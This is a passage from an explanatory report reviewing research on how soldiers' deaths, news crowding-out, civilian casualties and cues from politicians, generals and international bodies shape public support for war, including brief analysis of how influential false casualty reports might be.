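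The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The estimate for accidental deaths is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of combat deaths. Newspapers also gave accidents no detectable extra coverage, so people may not have heard of them. The estimated effect of allies' deaths is about a quarter of that of a country's own, and is only borderline statistically significant.

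After a combat death, newspapers printed more articles about Afghanistan, and so more negative words in total, but the number of negative words per article did not rise. Younger, poorer and less educated respondents reacted more strongly than others. Most of the evidence comes from two countries, since 81 of the 120 combat deaths during the interview periods were American and 21 were British.

### From one week to a whole war

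Suppose 54 per cent of a country's public wants to leave, and three of its soldiers die in combat in one week. By this estimate, support for withdrawal would be 54 + 3 × 0.8, or 56.4 per cent, among people interviewed at the end of that week. If four allied soldiers also died, support would rise by another 0.8 points. A poll of a thousand people would usually miss a change of this size, because its margin of error is about three points.

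The effect of 0.8 points per death cannot simply be multiplied by a country's total deaths. Poland lost fewer than 50 soldiers, but 45 deaths would add 36 points, enough to bring support for withdrawal to 90 per cent. The American total of more than 2,000 deaths would add over 1,600 points, which is impossible.

The multiplication fails mainly because the effect fades. In a draft of the same paper, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2023) separated deaths on the most recent day from those two to seven days earlier. Each of the most recent deaths added 1.6 points to support for withdrawal, and each of the earlier ones added 0.6. If every death added 0.8 points for exactly a week and then nothing, a country that lost one soldier a week would have support 0.8 points higher than otherwise. After five years and 260 deaths, the difference would still be 0.8 points, whereas multiplication would give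 208.

Some of the effect may well last longer than that, but the method cannot show it because the term for each country and year absorbs whatever has built up from earlier years. Fetzer and colleagues say they did not design the study to measure the long-term effect of accumulated deaths, so their finding does not confirm or refute Mueller's rule, which is about running totals of deaths.

Each death also had less effect on opinion as the war went on. President Obama announced a large reinforcement, the "surge", in December 2009. In the 2023 draft, a combat death added 1.1 points to support for withdrawal before 2010. From 2010 the estimated effect was 1.8 points lower, so slightly negative but probably not distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that people had become used to the losses, or that they learned less from one more death when so many more soldiers were in the field.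 Baum and Groeling's theory, in which each new report counts for less as information accumulates, predicts the same pattern. The newspapers' response to a death also seems to have weakened, but that change was well within the margin of error, so the public may have stopped reacting to news it was still receiving.

The researchers also ran a survey experiment on 1,029 Americans in 2020. Everyone read that Afghanistan was now the longest war in modern American history. One group also learned how many American troops had died in action, and another learned the figure for NATO allies. Everyone then chose between sending more troops, keeping the number the same, reducing it and withdrawing completely, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4. Learning the American figure moved the average response towards withdrawal by 0.13 without statistical adjustments and by 0.20 with them. The paper describes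 the 0.20 effect as making people up to 20 per cent more likely to support withdrawal, but it is a fifth of one step on the scale. The allied figure had a smaller effect that could be zero, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence on its own, and Berinsky had found little response when he told Americans the true toll in Iraq.

### When a final crowds out the news

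Deaths and coverage rose together, but that does not prove that coverage changed opinion. People could have heard of the deaths from friends, or from politicians who had changed their tone. To isolate the effect of the news, Fetzer and colleagues used major sports finals, which take newspaper space and reporters away from the war without affecting the war itself. The finals were in basketball for the United States, hockey for Canada and football for Europe. All were between clubs, so they were unlikely to stir up national feeling. The researchers left out elections, which also crowd out other news, because an election can change people's views of a war directly.

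They then tested whether a death had the same effect on people interviewed on the day of a final or the day after. On ordinary days, each combat death added 0.7 points to support for withdrawal. Around a final, the effect was one point lower, at −0.3, which is statistically no different from zero. In the example of three deaths in a week, support would rise by about two points in an ordinary week but would not detectably rise among people interviewed around a final.

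The effect of a death on newspaper coverage also stopped being statistically detectable around finals, but the estimate fell by only about two-fifths, from 0.11 to 0.07. That drop does not easily explain why opinion stopped responding altogether. The articles that still appeared may have been less prominent, though the data on page numbers are too imprecise to tell. Or people may have skipped them because they were thinking about the match, in which case the finals worked as much by distracting readers as by displacing coverage.

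The test also rests on only 13 days when a final coincided with recent combat deaths, 11 in the United States and two in Britain. Pew interviewed 810 people on those days. Every American final followed a week with at least one combat death, so the study has no American final after a week without one for comparison. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the researchers assigned the match dates at random 500 times, and the real result was more extreme than most of the random ones. This makes a chance result less likely, but 13 days is little evidence for a general claim that sport stops the public from reacting to war deaths.

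Stronger evidence that other events crowd out war news comes from American television. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, studied the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between 2000 and 2011. They measured how busy each day's news was by the length of the first three stories, excluding any about Israel or Palestine, in the half-hour evening bulletins of ABC, CBS and NBC. When those stories ran four minutes longer after an attack by either side, the bulletin was about a third less likely to mention the conflict at all. Their results also cast some doubt on the sports test, because only the football World Cup, among the sports events they examined, made the news measurably busier. Fetzer and colleagues did find that newspapers printed more sports articles around finals, but a basketball final may take little time from the evening news.

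Durante and Zhuravskaya mainly asked whether military planners take advantage of busy news days. Zhuravskaya (2017) reports in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* that Israeli forces carried out a deadly attack on 38.7 per cent of ordinary days and on 53.2 per cent of days around scheduled events that dominate American news, such as elections and presidential inaugurations. Other results also fit deliberate timing. Attacks did not increase before natural disasters, which fill the news but can't be predicted. Targeted killings, which commanders can rarely postpone, showed no link with the news, and neither did Israeli attacks with light weapons or Palestinian attacks.

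The timing of Israeli attacks was linked to the next day's news. American bulletins were more likely to mention an attack on the day it happened, but the following day's reports were much more likely to show funerals and interview the victims' relatives. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, soon to be chief of staff of the Israeli armed forces, said that officers took into account that "a photograph of a tank speaks against us on CNN". The researchers saw no orders, so they inferred the motive from the pattern. They did not measure whether the timing protected American opinion of Israel. The study is good evidence that other news displaces reports of a conflict, and that a government behaved as though this mattered.

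### Deaths close to home

Another approach compares places instead of days, since some towns lose more soldiers than others in the same war. Gartner, Segura and Wilkening (1997) did this for Vietnam. They found that the number of deaths from a person's county was related to that person's view of the president's Vietnam policy, especially early in the war. Fetzer and colleagues note that the study covered only California and that the differences between counties, unlike interview dates, were not random. Counties that send more young people to the army may also differ in their politics.

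In *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007), Karol and Miguel compared the change in President Bush's share of the vote between 2000 and 2004 across American states. Using the change controls for lasting political differences between states. Bush did worse where more soldiers per head had been killed or wounded in Iraq. Karol and Miguel estimated that he would have won nearly 2 per cent more of the national vote without the war's roughly 10,000 American casualties.

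Karol and Miguel's arithmetic suggests that the news must have carried much of the effect. The average county had about 37,000 voters and had seen about three of its people killed or wounded. Even if each casualty had changed the minds of dozens of friends and neighbours, the change in the vote would have been too small to detect. Local news reaches far more people, and about 15 newspaper articles in the home state covered each soldier who died. Karol and Miguel think that such reports made voters believe the national toll was higher, or kept the war on their minds.

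The figure of 2 per cent needs the same caution as the 0.8 points in Afghanistan. Comparing states measures how much worse Bush did in states with more casualties, but not how the war changed his vote in every state alike, for example by rallying voters or turning them against him. Karol and Miguel accept that the national effect could have been larger or smaller than their local estimate implies, or even favourable to Bush.

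Timing seems to matter in elections as well. Gartner and Segura found that members of Congress whose districts had lost unusually many soldiers in the weeks before the 2006 midterms did worse in the election, according to UC Davis' *War Casualties and the Presidential Election*. However, *Casualties and Incumbents* (2011), which used election results from 23 countries and British survey data, concluded that higher casualties can increase the governing party's share of the vote. It explains this using psychologists' work on commitment in romantic relationships, where people who have already given up a great deal become less willing to leave. An influence operation that made losses seem heavier could strengthen that commitment in some voters while weakening support in others.

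### An actor who can flood or distract attention

These studies allow a rough estimate of what false reports of deaths might do. A real combat death in Afghanistan moved opinion by 0.8 points, averaged over everyone, including people who never heard of it. If half the public had heard of it, their opinion would have moved by 1.6 points on average. A false report that one person in ten saw and believed, and that affected them as strongly, would then move the national figure by 0.16 points for a few days. A steady stream of such reports could keep the figure slightly raised, but people may also stop reacting, as the surge shows.

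Estimates from real deaths probably overstate the effect of a false report. A real death comes with an official announcement, a name and days of coverage in newspapers, which people trust to differing degrees but which seldom invent casualties. A fabricated video, however, can show weeping relatives immediately, whereas television reached them only on the second day. None of the studies measured how much difference that makes.

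Distraction doesn't require anyone to believe anything false, and if the sports test is right, it can cancel the public's reaction to real deaths for a day or two. But it mostly helps those who want a war to continue undisturbed, usually the government fighting it or an ally worried about foreign opinion. An enemy who hopes that losses will drive the other side's troops home needs the public to notice them. If such an enemy floods social media with invented funerals, it may draw attention to the war's cost, or it may hide the real deaths among the fake ones and lead people to doubt both. The Afghan data cannot show which is more likely, because every death in them was real.

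It is uncertain how well the crowding-out result applies to social media. An evening bulletin lasts half an hour, so an editor who adds one story must cut another. A social media feed has no fixed length, so a flood of unrelated posts need not remove a report of a soldier's death. The flood can still push the report further down the feed, since people have limited time and the platform's ranking system decides what they see first. A cup final also holds the attention of millions at once, which few networks of fake accounts could match.

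The newspapers of 2007 to 2011 also gave researchers a reasonable idea of what people across a country were reading. Two people in the same town may now see entirely different accounts of the same week, one full of soldiers' deaths and the other without any mention of the war. Fetzer and colleagues predict that governments and their rivals will use social media to mobilise, distract or disrupt public opinion in wartime, but they did not study social media. To test this prediction with their method, a researcher would need to know what each respondent had seen before the interview, as well as the interview date.

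## Survey experiments on casualties, success and civilian harm

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups of respondents different information and compare their answers. Fetzer and colleagues could only measure reactions to real deaths, but survey researchers can describe hypothetical ones and change one detail of the war at a time. The drawback is that respondents react to a few sentences on a screen, often about a fictional war.

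A message can change what people believe about a fact, such as how many soldiers have died, without changing whether they support the war. In the simple model of casualty tolerance, learning that 1,500 soldiers have died rather than 1,000 doesn't change support among people whose limit, T, is 100 or 10,000.

### Soldiers' deaths

When Berinsky told Americans the true toll in Iraq, their opinion of the war barely changed, but the correction may have been too small to have a detectable effect. In *Echoes of Vietnam?*, Boettcher and Cobb (2006) asked American students in February 2005 how many U.S. soldiers had died in postwar Iraq. The true figure was 1,464 and the median guess was 1,000. By Mueller's slope, correcting an estimate from 1,000 to 1,464 would lower support by about 2.5 points. An experiment with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of about six points on the difference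 between the groups, so it would usually miss a change of that size. If other Americans guessed much as these students did, Berinsky's result is evidence against a large effect of the toll but not against a small one.

People also learn little from a running total about what will happen next. Gartner (2008), in *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War*, argued that people use recent deaths, and whether deaths are rising or falling, to predict how deadly a war will be. A hundred deaths last month look worse if there were fifty the month before than if there were two hundred. In his six experiments with almost 3,000 people, three about Iraq and three about hypothetical interventions, support fell when recent deaths were higher and when the trend was upward. Berinsky's respondents learned a total without a trend, which may be why it changed their views so little. Settled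 opinions about Iraq probably don't explain the difference, since half of Gartner's experiments were about Iraq too.

*Life and Limb* (2020) used a series of survey experiments to compare responses to fatal and non-fatal casualties. Military medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died, so the wounded make up a growing share of American casualties. The general public was mostly insensitive to the difference between the two, while people with close ties to the military distinguished them better. This suggests that most people would not notice if a report failed to separate the wounded from the dead, but it is not evidence that the number of casualties has no effect.

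Averages can also hide differences between a president's supporters and opponents. Boettcher and Cobb gave most of their 383 students a made-up *New York Times* report of a Marine attack near the Iraqi city of Karbala. Some versions mentioned only American deaths, either five or 25. Others added dead insurgents, always five for each American, and a control group read no article. Among students who had not backed Bush in 2004, reading about American deaths alone raised the probability of wanting to withdraw the troops by 25 percentage points and of calling progress in Iraq "very unsuccessful" by 19. Bush's supporters barely changed their answers to either question. The groups were small, and the 25-point change is only borderline statistically significant. Whether the article reported five American deaths or 25 made little difference, so the students seem to have reacted to the mention of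 deaths, and mainly when it confirmed what they already thought.

Other messages are about what the deaths mean, so they could affect T. *Reassessing American Casualty Sensitivity* describes two experiments in which Americans learned that the casualties of earlier wars had fallen unequally on richer and poorer people. Their tolerance for casualties fell, although they had not been told that more soldiers had died.

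Leaders may try to raise T by presenting the dead as a reason to continue. By 2006, supporters of the Iraq war were arguing that leaving would waste the sacrifices already made. According to *Lessons for Obama in study of Bush efforts to 'frame' Iraq war* (2009), researchers at North Carolina State University found that this argument strengthened support among some people but made others less willing to accept further casualties and spending. Peace Science Digest's *The true cost of human life and why it matters* summarises research by Miller and Barber in which the argument did not persuade Americans. The number of casualties also had little effect on their support, and money already spent made them want to leave. These results cast some doubt on the idea that losses make voters more committed to a war, at least in the United States.

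### Expected success

In 2004, American officers in Iraq began telling reporters how many insurgents their troops had killed in particular battles. The Pentagon had avoided such counts since Vietnam, where they were often exaggerated. A Marine spokesman defended the change to Boettcher and Cobb, saying the public could hardly judge an operation's success without knowing the enemy's losses.

In August 2005, Boettcher and Cobb had 126 students read an article about a battle in which 25 Americans died. When the article did not mention enemy deaths, 38 per cent called the battle a success, compared with 65 per cent when it added that 125 insurgents had died.

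Reporting enemy deaths had a smaller effect on views of the war than on views of the battle. In the February experiment, articles with enemy deaths raised the probability that a Bush supporter would call postwar progress "very successful" by 14 points, which was borderline significant. They had no clear effect on whether students in either camp wanted to keep the troops in Iraq. The comparison between battle and war is rough because different students answered the two sets of questions.

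Johns and Davies (2019), in *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action*, varied the prospect of success directly. In early 2010 they asked representative samples of more than 2,000 people each in the United States and Britain about air strikes on Iran's nuclear plant at Bushehr. An invented expert predicted that the strikes would slow the weapons programme by one or ten years and kill 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 people. Respondents rated their support from 0 to 6.

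Randomly assigning the forecasts avoids the problem that Berinsky and Druckman raised about surveys, because the forecast each person read could not be a by-product of supporting the strikes. In both countries, the prospect of success moved support less than the death toll did, and it did not make people more tolerant of deaths. If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler's argument about soldiers also applied to foreign civilians, a high toll should have reduced support less among people who expected a ten-year setback, but it did not.

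This is a narrow test of whether success matters. A one-year delay is still a partial success, and reading about it is different from watching a war go wrong for three years. Participants also saw no competing forecasts, whereas in a real war optimistic officials and pessimistic critics contradict each other daily, and people must first decide whom to believe.

### Civilian deaths caused by one's own forces

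Earlier polls suggested that the public cares a lot about foreign civilians. Support for a war is about ten points lower when the question mentions civilian casualties. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found a 17-point gap when they asked about a military action that would cause 2,000 civilian deaths. Johns and Davies distrust these figures because mentioning civilian deaths in the question gives respondents an argument against the war. They instead placed the deaths inside longer descriptions in four experiments, two in both countries and two in Britain only.

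In one experiment, Johns and Davies described air strikes on an unnamed country that was secretly developing nuclear weapons. The description either gave an expert's estimate of 100 or 3,000 civilian deaths or didn't mention civilians. Support was lower in both countries when the estimate was 3,000. In Britain, support was almost the same with an estimate of 100 as with no mention of civilians, which suggests people may have assumed there would be some deaths. Johns and Davies also varied whether the country was mainly Christian or Muslim and whether it was a democracy, but neither detail changed how strongly people reacted to the deaths.

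In the Bushehr experiment, support fell noticeably between 50 and 500 deaths and again between 5,000 and 50,000, but changed little between 500 and 5,000. Average support was about the same whether people read of "civilian casualties", "ordinary Iranians dying" or, for some British respondents, innocent people, many of them women and children, although Johns and Davies had expected the wording to make a difference.

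A phrase may be too weak to arouse sympathy, so in a British experiment Johns and Davies used a realistic newspaper report that told one victim's story. The report described a British air strike in the Middle East that killed 10 or 100 civilians. The victim was a 35-year-old man, a 35-year-old woman or a two-year-old boy. Some readers saw no photograph, some saw the victim healthy before the strike, and some saw the victim lying injured. About 1,900 people then rated how justifiable the strike was and how uncomfortable it made them. The table shows the change in their average ratings, with standard errors in brackets.

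| Change in the newspaper report | Strike was justifiable | Felt uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dead instead of 10 | −0.33 (0.07) | +0.07 (0.08) |
| Woman instead of man | −0.11 (0.09) | +0.26 (0.10) |
| Child instead of man | −0.03 (0.09) | +0.13 (0.10) |
| Photograph of healthy victim instead of none | +0.02 (0.09) | −0.20 (0.10) |
| Photograph of injured victim instead of none | +0.03 (0.09) | −0.02 (0.10) |

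People's judgement of the strike changed with the number of deaths but not with the victim's story, which affected only their discomfort. The number of deaths had no detectable effect on discomfort. The photographs had less effect than expected, since people who saw a healthy victim felt slightly more comfortable than those who saw no picture. Johns and Davies conclude that people weigh civilian deaths mainly as a drawback of a strike. They acknowledge that stronger pictures might have had more effect, and theirs showed only three people.

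The last experiment compared the effects of foreign civilian and British military deaths on support for sending troops abroad. About 2,600 Britons read that an intervention would probably kill either British service personnel or local civilians, with the toll set at one of ten levels from 5 to 5,000. Each step up lowered support, measured from 0 to 6, by 0.09 points if the dead were soldiers and 0.05 if they were civilians. A tenfold increase in deaths, which is three steps, therefore lowered support by 0.27 points for soldiers and 0.15 for civilians, and going from 5 to 5,000 deaths reduced it by about 0.8 and 0.45. On these estimates a foreign civilian's death counted for a little over half as much as a soldier's, though the difference is only borderline significant. Respondents were no less tolerant of civilian deaths when the intervention was meant to stop human rights abuses than when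 it was meant to secure oil.

James Igoe Walsh's experiments on precision weapons (2015), which recruited participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, found similar results. According to Johns and Davies, support for using force fell when he mentioned civilian casualties and fell further when he raised the likely proportion of civilians among the dead. As in their own study, the estimated effect of civilian deaths looked larger than that of success. Johns and Davies suspect that part of Walsh's result came from describing the civilians as "innocent", although the word made no difference in their own Iran experiment.

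Stephen Roblin's doctoral research at Cornell University, the subject of Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?*, used six survey experiments, two of them on nationally representative samples. Support for force was lower when civilian deaths were described as foreseeable rather than accidental, and lower still when they were described as intentional. People remained concerned about civilians when a strike was militarily effective, but its effectiveness influenced how strongly they reacted. That differs from the Bushehr result, perhaps because a strike that works is more persuasive than a forecast of delay.

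Beliefs about what other people accept may be easier to change than a person's own limit on civilian casualties. PsyPost (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers showed participants data suggesting their political group either strongly opposed civilian casualties or largely accepted them. Participants changed their beliefs about their group, but not their own judgement of how many casualties were acceptable.

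### Civilian deaths on an ally's side

News of civilian deaths can raise support for involvement in a war if someone else caused them. *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement* (Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin, 2024) studied American opinion on helping Ukraine against Russia. In one experiment, 1,200 people, half Republicans and half Democrats, read an illustrated article about the war. One version reported that Russia's invasion had killed or injured more than 100,000 Ukrainian civilians, many of them in attacks on homes, schools and hospitals. The other described the situation only as complicated and uncertain.

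People who read about the casualties scored 0.24 points higher on a seven-point index of support for American help to Ukraine, and the gain appeared among both Republicans and Democrats. The article also changed a factual belief. Its readers gave higher estimates of the number of civilians killed or injured in the previous week, though only by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale.

A short description of Ukraine had a bigger effect than the casualties did. Before the article, some people read that Ukraine was socially and politically similar to the United States, and others read that it was different. The first group scored 0.40 points higher on the same index. Most Americans have little first-hand knowledge of Ukraine's institutions, so their picture of the country may be easier to change than their awareness that civilians are dying there.

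Two further experiments, each with about 800 Americans, help explain the result. In the first, a nationally representative sample read the same articles. Reports of civilian casualties raised support by 0.18 points, and readers reported more empathy. Kraitzman and colleagues infer that empathy produced the support, which is reasonable but unproven, because the experiment did not randomly assign empathy and measured it after support. In the second, everyone read about 100,000 Ukrainian casualties, described to some as civilians and to others as soldiers. Support was 0.22 points higher when they were described as civilians. These articles had no pictures, so text alone was enough to produce an effect.

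Kraitzman and colleagues showed 300 Americans ten pairs of hypothetical wars, each between an American ally and an adversary, and asked which of the two allies should get more help. Civilian casualties on each side ranged from none to 100,000. An ally with 100,000 civilian casualties was about 40 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one with none. Accounts of particular attacks on the ally's civilians, such as the shelling of a residential area, raised its chance of being chosen by as much as 20 points. Neither the adversary's civilian casualties nor the length of the war had a detectable effect.

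The 40-point difference is not directly comparable with the small changes on the Ukraine index, because respondents had to choose one ally and could not say that the United States should help neither. A large death toll can decide which of two unknown countries people choose without increasing their support for intervention. The survey also labeled one country an ally and the other an adversary before describing the war, which helps explain why the adversary's deaths had no apparent effect. In many real wars, people disagree about which side deserves which label.

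### True and invented atrocity stories

Most of the wars and reports in these experiments were invented, including the account of a Marine attack that students read and the professor's forecast of the toll at Bushehr. Participants had no particular reason to doubt them, so the results measure the effect of reports that people believe. A false atrocity story would presumably shift their opinions about as much as a true one if they believed it.

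Getting people to believe a false report is the harder part for an influence operation. If one American in ten believed it, and it moved them as much as the Ukraine article moved its readers, the national average would rise by only 0.024 points on the seven-point index. A true report can reach more people and hold up when checked, because reporters, survivors and investigators can confirm it independently.

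Generative AI makes vivid pictures of victims cheap to produce, but in the British newspaper experiment, pictures of a victim did not change people's judgement of the strike. Readers in that experiment already accepted that the deaths were real. In a war, a picture may also serve as evidence that a killing happened, so it might matter more to someone who doubts it, but none of these experiments tested that.

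Casualty numbers did more to change opinions, but the public is often poorly informed about them. Johns and Davies examined coverage of Iraq in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* between 2003 and 2011. Reports of civilian deaths were less detailed than reports of soldiers' deaths, and the number was often missing or disputed. This leaves room for false figures that are too high or too low. Johns and Davies also describe an experiment by Gartner in which the deaths of servicewomen affected opinion disproportionately, but only when the overall numbers and trend were unclear. If the same holds for civilians, a prompt and trusted count would limit the influence of individual stories, true or false.

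A dispute about intent is harder to settle than one about numbers. Investigators may establish within days that a bomb hit a school but take months to learn why, if they ever do. Roblin's results suggest that opinion could meanwhile shift depending on whether people think the attack was deliberate, even if everyone agrees on the toll.

The effect of an atrocity story also depends on whom it accuses. Americans would probably support a war less if they believed their own forces had killed civilians, but would be more willing to help an ally if they believed an enemy had killed the ally's civilians. Russia has repeatedly claimed that Ukraine targets Russian civilians. The experiment with paired wars suggests that such claims do little to reduce willingness to help Ukraine among Americans who see Russia as the adversary. Kraitzman and colleagues warn that false casualty reports could push opinion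 towards or against intervention, and could also make people sceptical of authentic reports. Campaigns that deny real atrocities rely on that scepticism.

### From a survey to a real war

In all these experiments, people answered within minutes of receiving the message. An effect of 0.2 or 0.3 points on a short scale may vanish by the next day, and surveying people only once cannot show whether it does. In Afghanistan, even real deaths seem to have lost much of their effect on opinion within a week.

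The respondents also read the material they were given, whereas people scrolling past a post about a war may not. Boettcher and Cobb's sample was small and made up of students, who were not typical Americans. The imaginary wars had no history, familiar politicians or party lines, so respondents had less reason to defend an existing opinion. Experiments about an unnamed country are probably a better guide to how people might react to a new and distant conflict than to how they would react in the third year of a war that divides the parties.

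The experiments also included no rebuttal to the message. In 1991 the US air force bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, killing several hundred civilians, many of them children. One poll found that 92 per cent of Americans knew about the attack, yet support for the Gulf War did not fall. Judging by the experiments, it should have fallen at least slightly. But the war was going well, and Americans also heard their government's claim that the shelter was a military command centre.

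By contrast, support for the Iraq war dropped sharply in 2004 after CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Roblin attributes the drop to revulsion at cruelty towards people who could not defend themselves, and officials could hardly present the abuse as an accident. But that spring was also the deadliest for American troops since the invasion, with 135 deaths in April alone. The photographs and the deaths reached the public within weeks of each other, so the polls cannot show how much of the drop each caused.

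## Survey experiments on whose word people follow

Americans who heard about the deaths in the Amiriyah shelter also heard their government call the building a command centre, so their opinion depended partly on whom they believed. Survey researchers can isolate a speaker's influence by showing every group the same claim but attributing it to a different source in each.

### Politicians and party experts

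In June 2006 Berinsky asked Americans about a hypothetical intervention in South Korea. Party cues influenced their answers, while information about casualties had no statistically significant effect. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) suspected that such results depend on the issue a researcher picks. A message can win over only people who disagree with it or have no view, so their number limits its effect. Guisinger and Saunders expected people to accept information from almost anyone when Democrats and Republicans hold similar views, but only from their own side when the parties are far apart.

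To test this, they asked roughly 2,000 Americans nine foreign policy questions in 2012. A control group read a short background note before each question. The other groups also read an expert opinion, which was the same for each group except that the text attributed it to experts with no stated party, to Democratic experts or to Republican experts.

The table compares two of the questions, whether to impose tariffs on China for manipulating its currency and whether to bomb Iran's nuclear programme. The experts opposed both. The first row shows the share of the control group in favour, and the other rows show the change in percentage points.

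| Source of the expert view | Tariffs, Democrats | Tariffs, Republicans | Iran strike, Democrats | Iran strike, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 55% | 68% | 17% | 58% |
| Experts, no party | −26 | −21 | +1 | −7 |
| Democratic experts | −15 | −24 | +2 | −2 |
| Republican experts | −21 | −25 | −1 | −14 |

Every messenger reduced support for tariffs in both parties. On the Iran strike, where the parties were 41 points apart, the only detectable effect was that Republican experts lowered Republicans' support by 14 points. The margin of error on that drop is about ten points, because each group had about 180 Republicans. More than half of the Republicans who stopped supporting the strike answered "don't know" instead of opposing it.

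The theory predicted responses less well on Syria, the only other question about using force. Few people in either party shared the expert view, which favoured intervention, so it predicted that any messenger would raise support. In 2012 the message from experts with no stated party raised support among Democrats by nine points but hardly moved Republicans. Guisinger and Saunders repeated the question in late summer 2013, when an American strike on Syria seemed close, and found effects near zero for every messenger. They suspect that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had made people in both parties too weary of war to be persuaded.

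If, as the experiments suggest, people who see an issue in party terms stop listening to neutral experts, an influence operation could do harm without persuading anyone. Messages that deepen a party division would also weaken later corrections from outside the parties.

Cues had even weaker effects in British experiments. In early 2009 about 8,000 British troops were fighting in Afghanistan, and Reifler, Clarke and colleagues asked people about a proposal to send 2,000 more (*Prudence, Principle and Minimal Heuristics*, 2014). Among 1,111 people who read nothing about politicians' positions, 18 per cent approved and 65 per cent disapproved. Other groups read that Gordon Brown, the prime minister, or David Cameron, the leader of the opposition, supported or opposed the proposal. Brown's position made no detectable difference. Cameron's support raised approval to 23 per cent, the largest effect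 of any cue in the experiment. Naming the parties instead of their leaders was no more effective. Brown's government was already fighting the war, so people may have learned nothing new from his support.

The wider survey is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the public follows united leaders. All three main British parties had backed the war since 2001, when more than 60 per cent of the public favoured sending troops, but by February 2009 only about a fifth approved. People's views of the war's morality, or of its costs and benefits, predicted their approval much better than their feelings about party leaders did. That comparison overstates the importance of morality and of costs and benefits, because saying there is a strong moral case for a war is close to saying you support it. The experiment does not have this weakness, and it also found little effect from leaders.

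Reifler and colleagues suggest that leaders' cues have more influence when leaders disagree. Parties and leaders considerably influenced British opinion about the Iraq war, which bitterly divided politicians. If Reifler and colleagues are right, a war that splits the parties, as the Iran war did in the United States, gives politicians more influence over their own voters than a war they all support.

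### When criticism backfires

People may believe a politician because she belongs to their party, or because she has something to lose by making a statement, as when a Republican criticises a Republican president. *Political Elites and Public Support for War* (Howell and Kriner, 2007) compared these two reasons in an experiment with 1,617 Americans in the spring of 2006. Everyone read that President Bush saw considerable progress in Iraq and opposed a fixed timetable for withdrawal. Most also read that one of four groups agreed or disagreed with him: many Democrats in Congress, many Republicans in Congress, many members of the United Nations or many international aid organisations. Respondents then rated their agreement with Bush's policy from 1 to 7.

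With no second group, Republicans averaged 4.65 and Democrats 3.32. Democrats' support for the policy fell when Republicans in Congress opposed it. Republicans' support rose when Democrats in Congress agreed with the policy, but it also rose when they opposed it, which suggests that Republicans rallied behind a president under attack. The United Nations and the aid organisations had no detectable effect on either party. Only three of the sixteen comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so no single result deserves much confidence.

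Howell and Kriner found a similar pattern in more than 5,000 congressional speeches about Iraq between March 2003 and May 2006. When the critical share of a party's speeches was five points higher, support for the war among that party's voters was about 4.5 points lower. More criticism from Democrats went with more support for the war among Republicans. Members of Congress also listen to their voters, so we cannot tell from these figures who was following whom.

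By this reasoning, Vice President Vance's remark blaming the Iran war for his party's losses should have carried more weight with Republicans than anything a Democrat said about the war. It should also have carried more weight than a post from an unknown account, which lacks a party's trust and has nothing visible to lose.

### Generals

Military officers can claim expertise that most politicians lack. In the summer of 2012, James Golby, a professor at the US Military Academy, surveyed 5,500 American adults with Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the results as *Listening to the Generals*. According to CNAS (2013), military opposition lowered public support for using force abroad by seven percentage points and military support raised it by three, with Republicans responding most.

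Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, drew on several experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews. They concluded that senior officers can "nudge" public attitudes under certain conditions, with modest effects of three and seven points.

Opposition may count for more because people expect it less. If they assume that generals back the president's plans, hearing that they do adds little, whereas an officer who objects seems to know something and to be taking a risk. This explanation follows the same logic as Howell and Kriner's costly statements, but the survey did not test it directly.

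### The United Nations and NATO

In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) used survey data and an experiment on a hypothetical intervention to study how endorsements from international institutions affect American support for war. They argue that these endorsements matter most to people with little confidence in the president, who look abroad for a second opinion.

Mikulaschek (2017), in *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions*, tested whether unanimity in the United Nations Security Council matters to the public. The Council can authorise force with nine of its fifteen votes if none of the five permanent members uses its veto. Yet 89 per cent of its resolutions between 1989 and 2014 were unanimous, and governments make substantial compromises to get every vote. The study recruited 3,824 Americans online, who read about two crises. In one, a country invaded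 its neighbour to gain resources, and in the other a genocide had killed more than 13,000 civilians. Respondents said whether they favoured American military action, and whether they would blame their own government if the response to the invasion took longer and cost more than expected. The table gives approximate percentages.

| What people read about the Security Council | Favour force, invasion | Favour force, genocide | Blame own government |
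|---|---|---|---|
| Approved unanimously | 75 | 85 | 20 |
| Approved, with three small nearby countries against | 65 | 79 | 26 |
| Did not approve, because Russia vetoed | 62 | 76 | 34 |
| Did not approve, because most countries were opposed | 54 | 74 | 44 |

Support was hardly higher after approval over three objections than after a Russian veto. A president who wins a legally valid but divided vote may therefore gain little support at home. However, the experiment may exaggerate the value of unanimity, because the three dissenters were neighbours of the country under attack. Respondents could have taken their opposition to American troops as a sign that something was wrong with the plan. Dissent from three distant countries might have mattered less.

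The endorsement affected only people who trusted the body giving it. In the invasion scenario, people with no trust in the Security Council's judgement gave similar answers whatever it decided. Among those who trusted it completely, support was 45 points higher after a unanimous vote than after broad opposition.

Mikulaschek also examined which beliefs linked the vote to support. People who read of a unanimous vote expected more help from other countries, thought the intervention a better deal for the United States and saw it as more firmly legal. They did not think it more likely to succeed or more moral. For humanitarian wars, Chu (2025) argues instead that citizens of liberal democracies treat NATO's approval as a sign of what their own group expects, and he rejects explanations based on legality or shared burdens. Both may be right, since Mikulaschek studied the United Nations and Chu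 focused on NATO. Mikulaschek's evidence for why the vote affected support is weaker than his evidence that it did, because he randomly assigned the votes but not the beliefs.

### Other ordinary people

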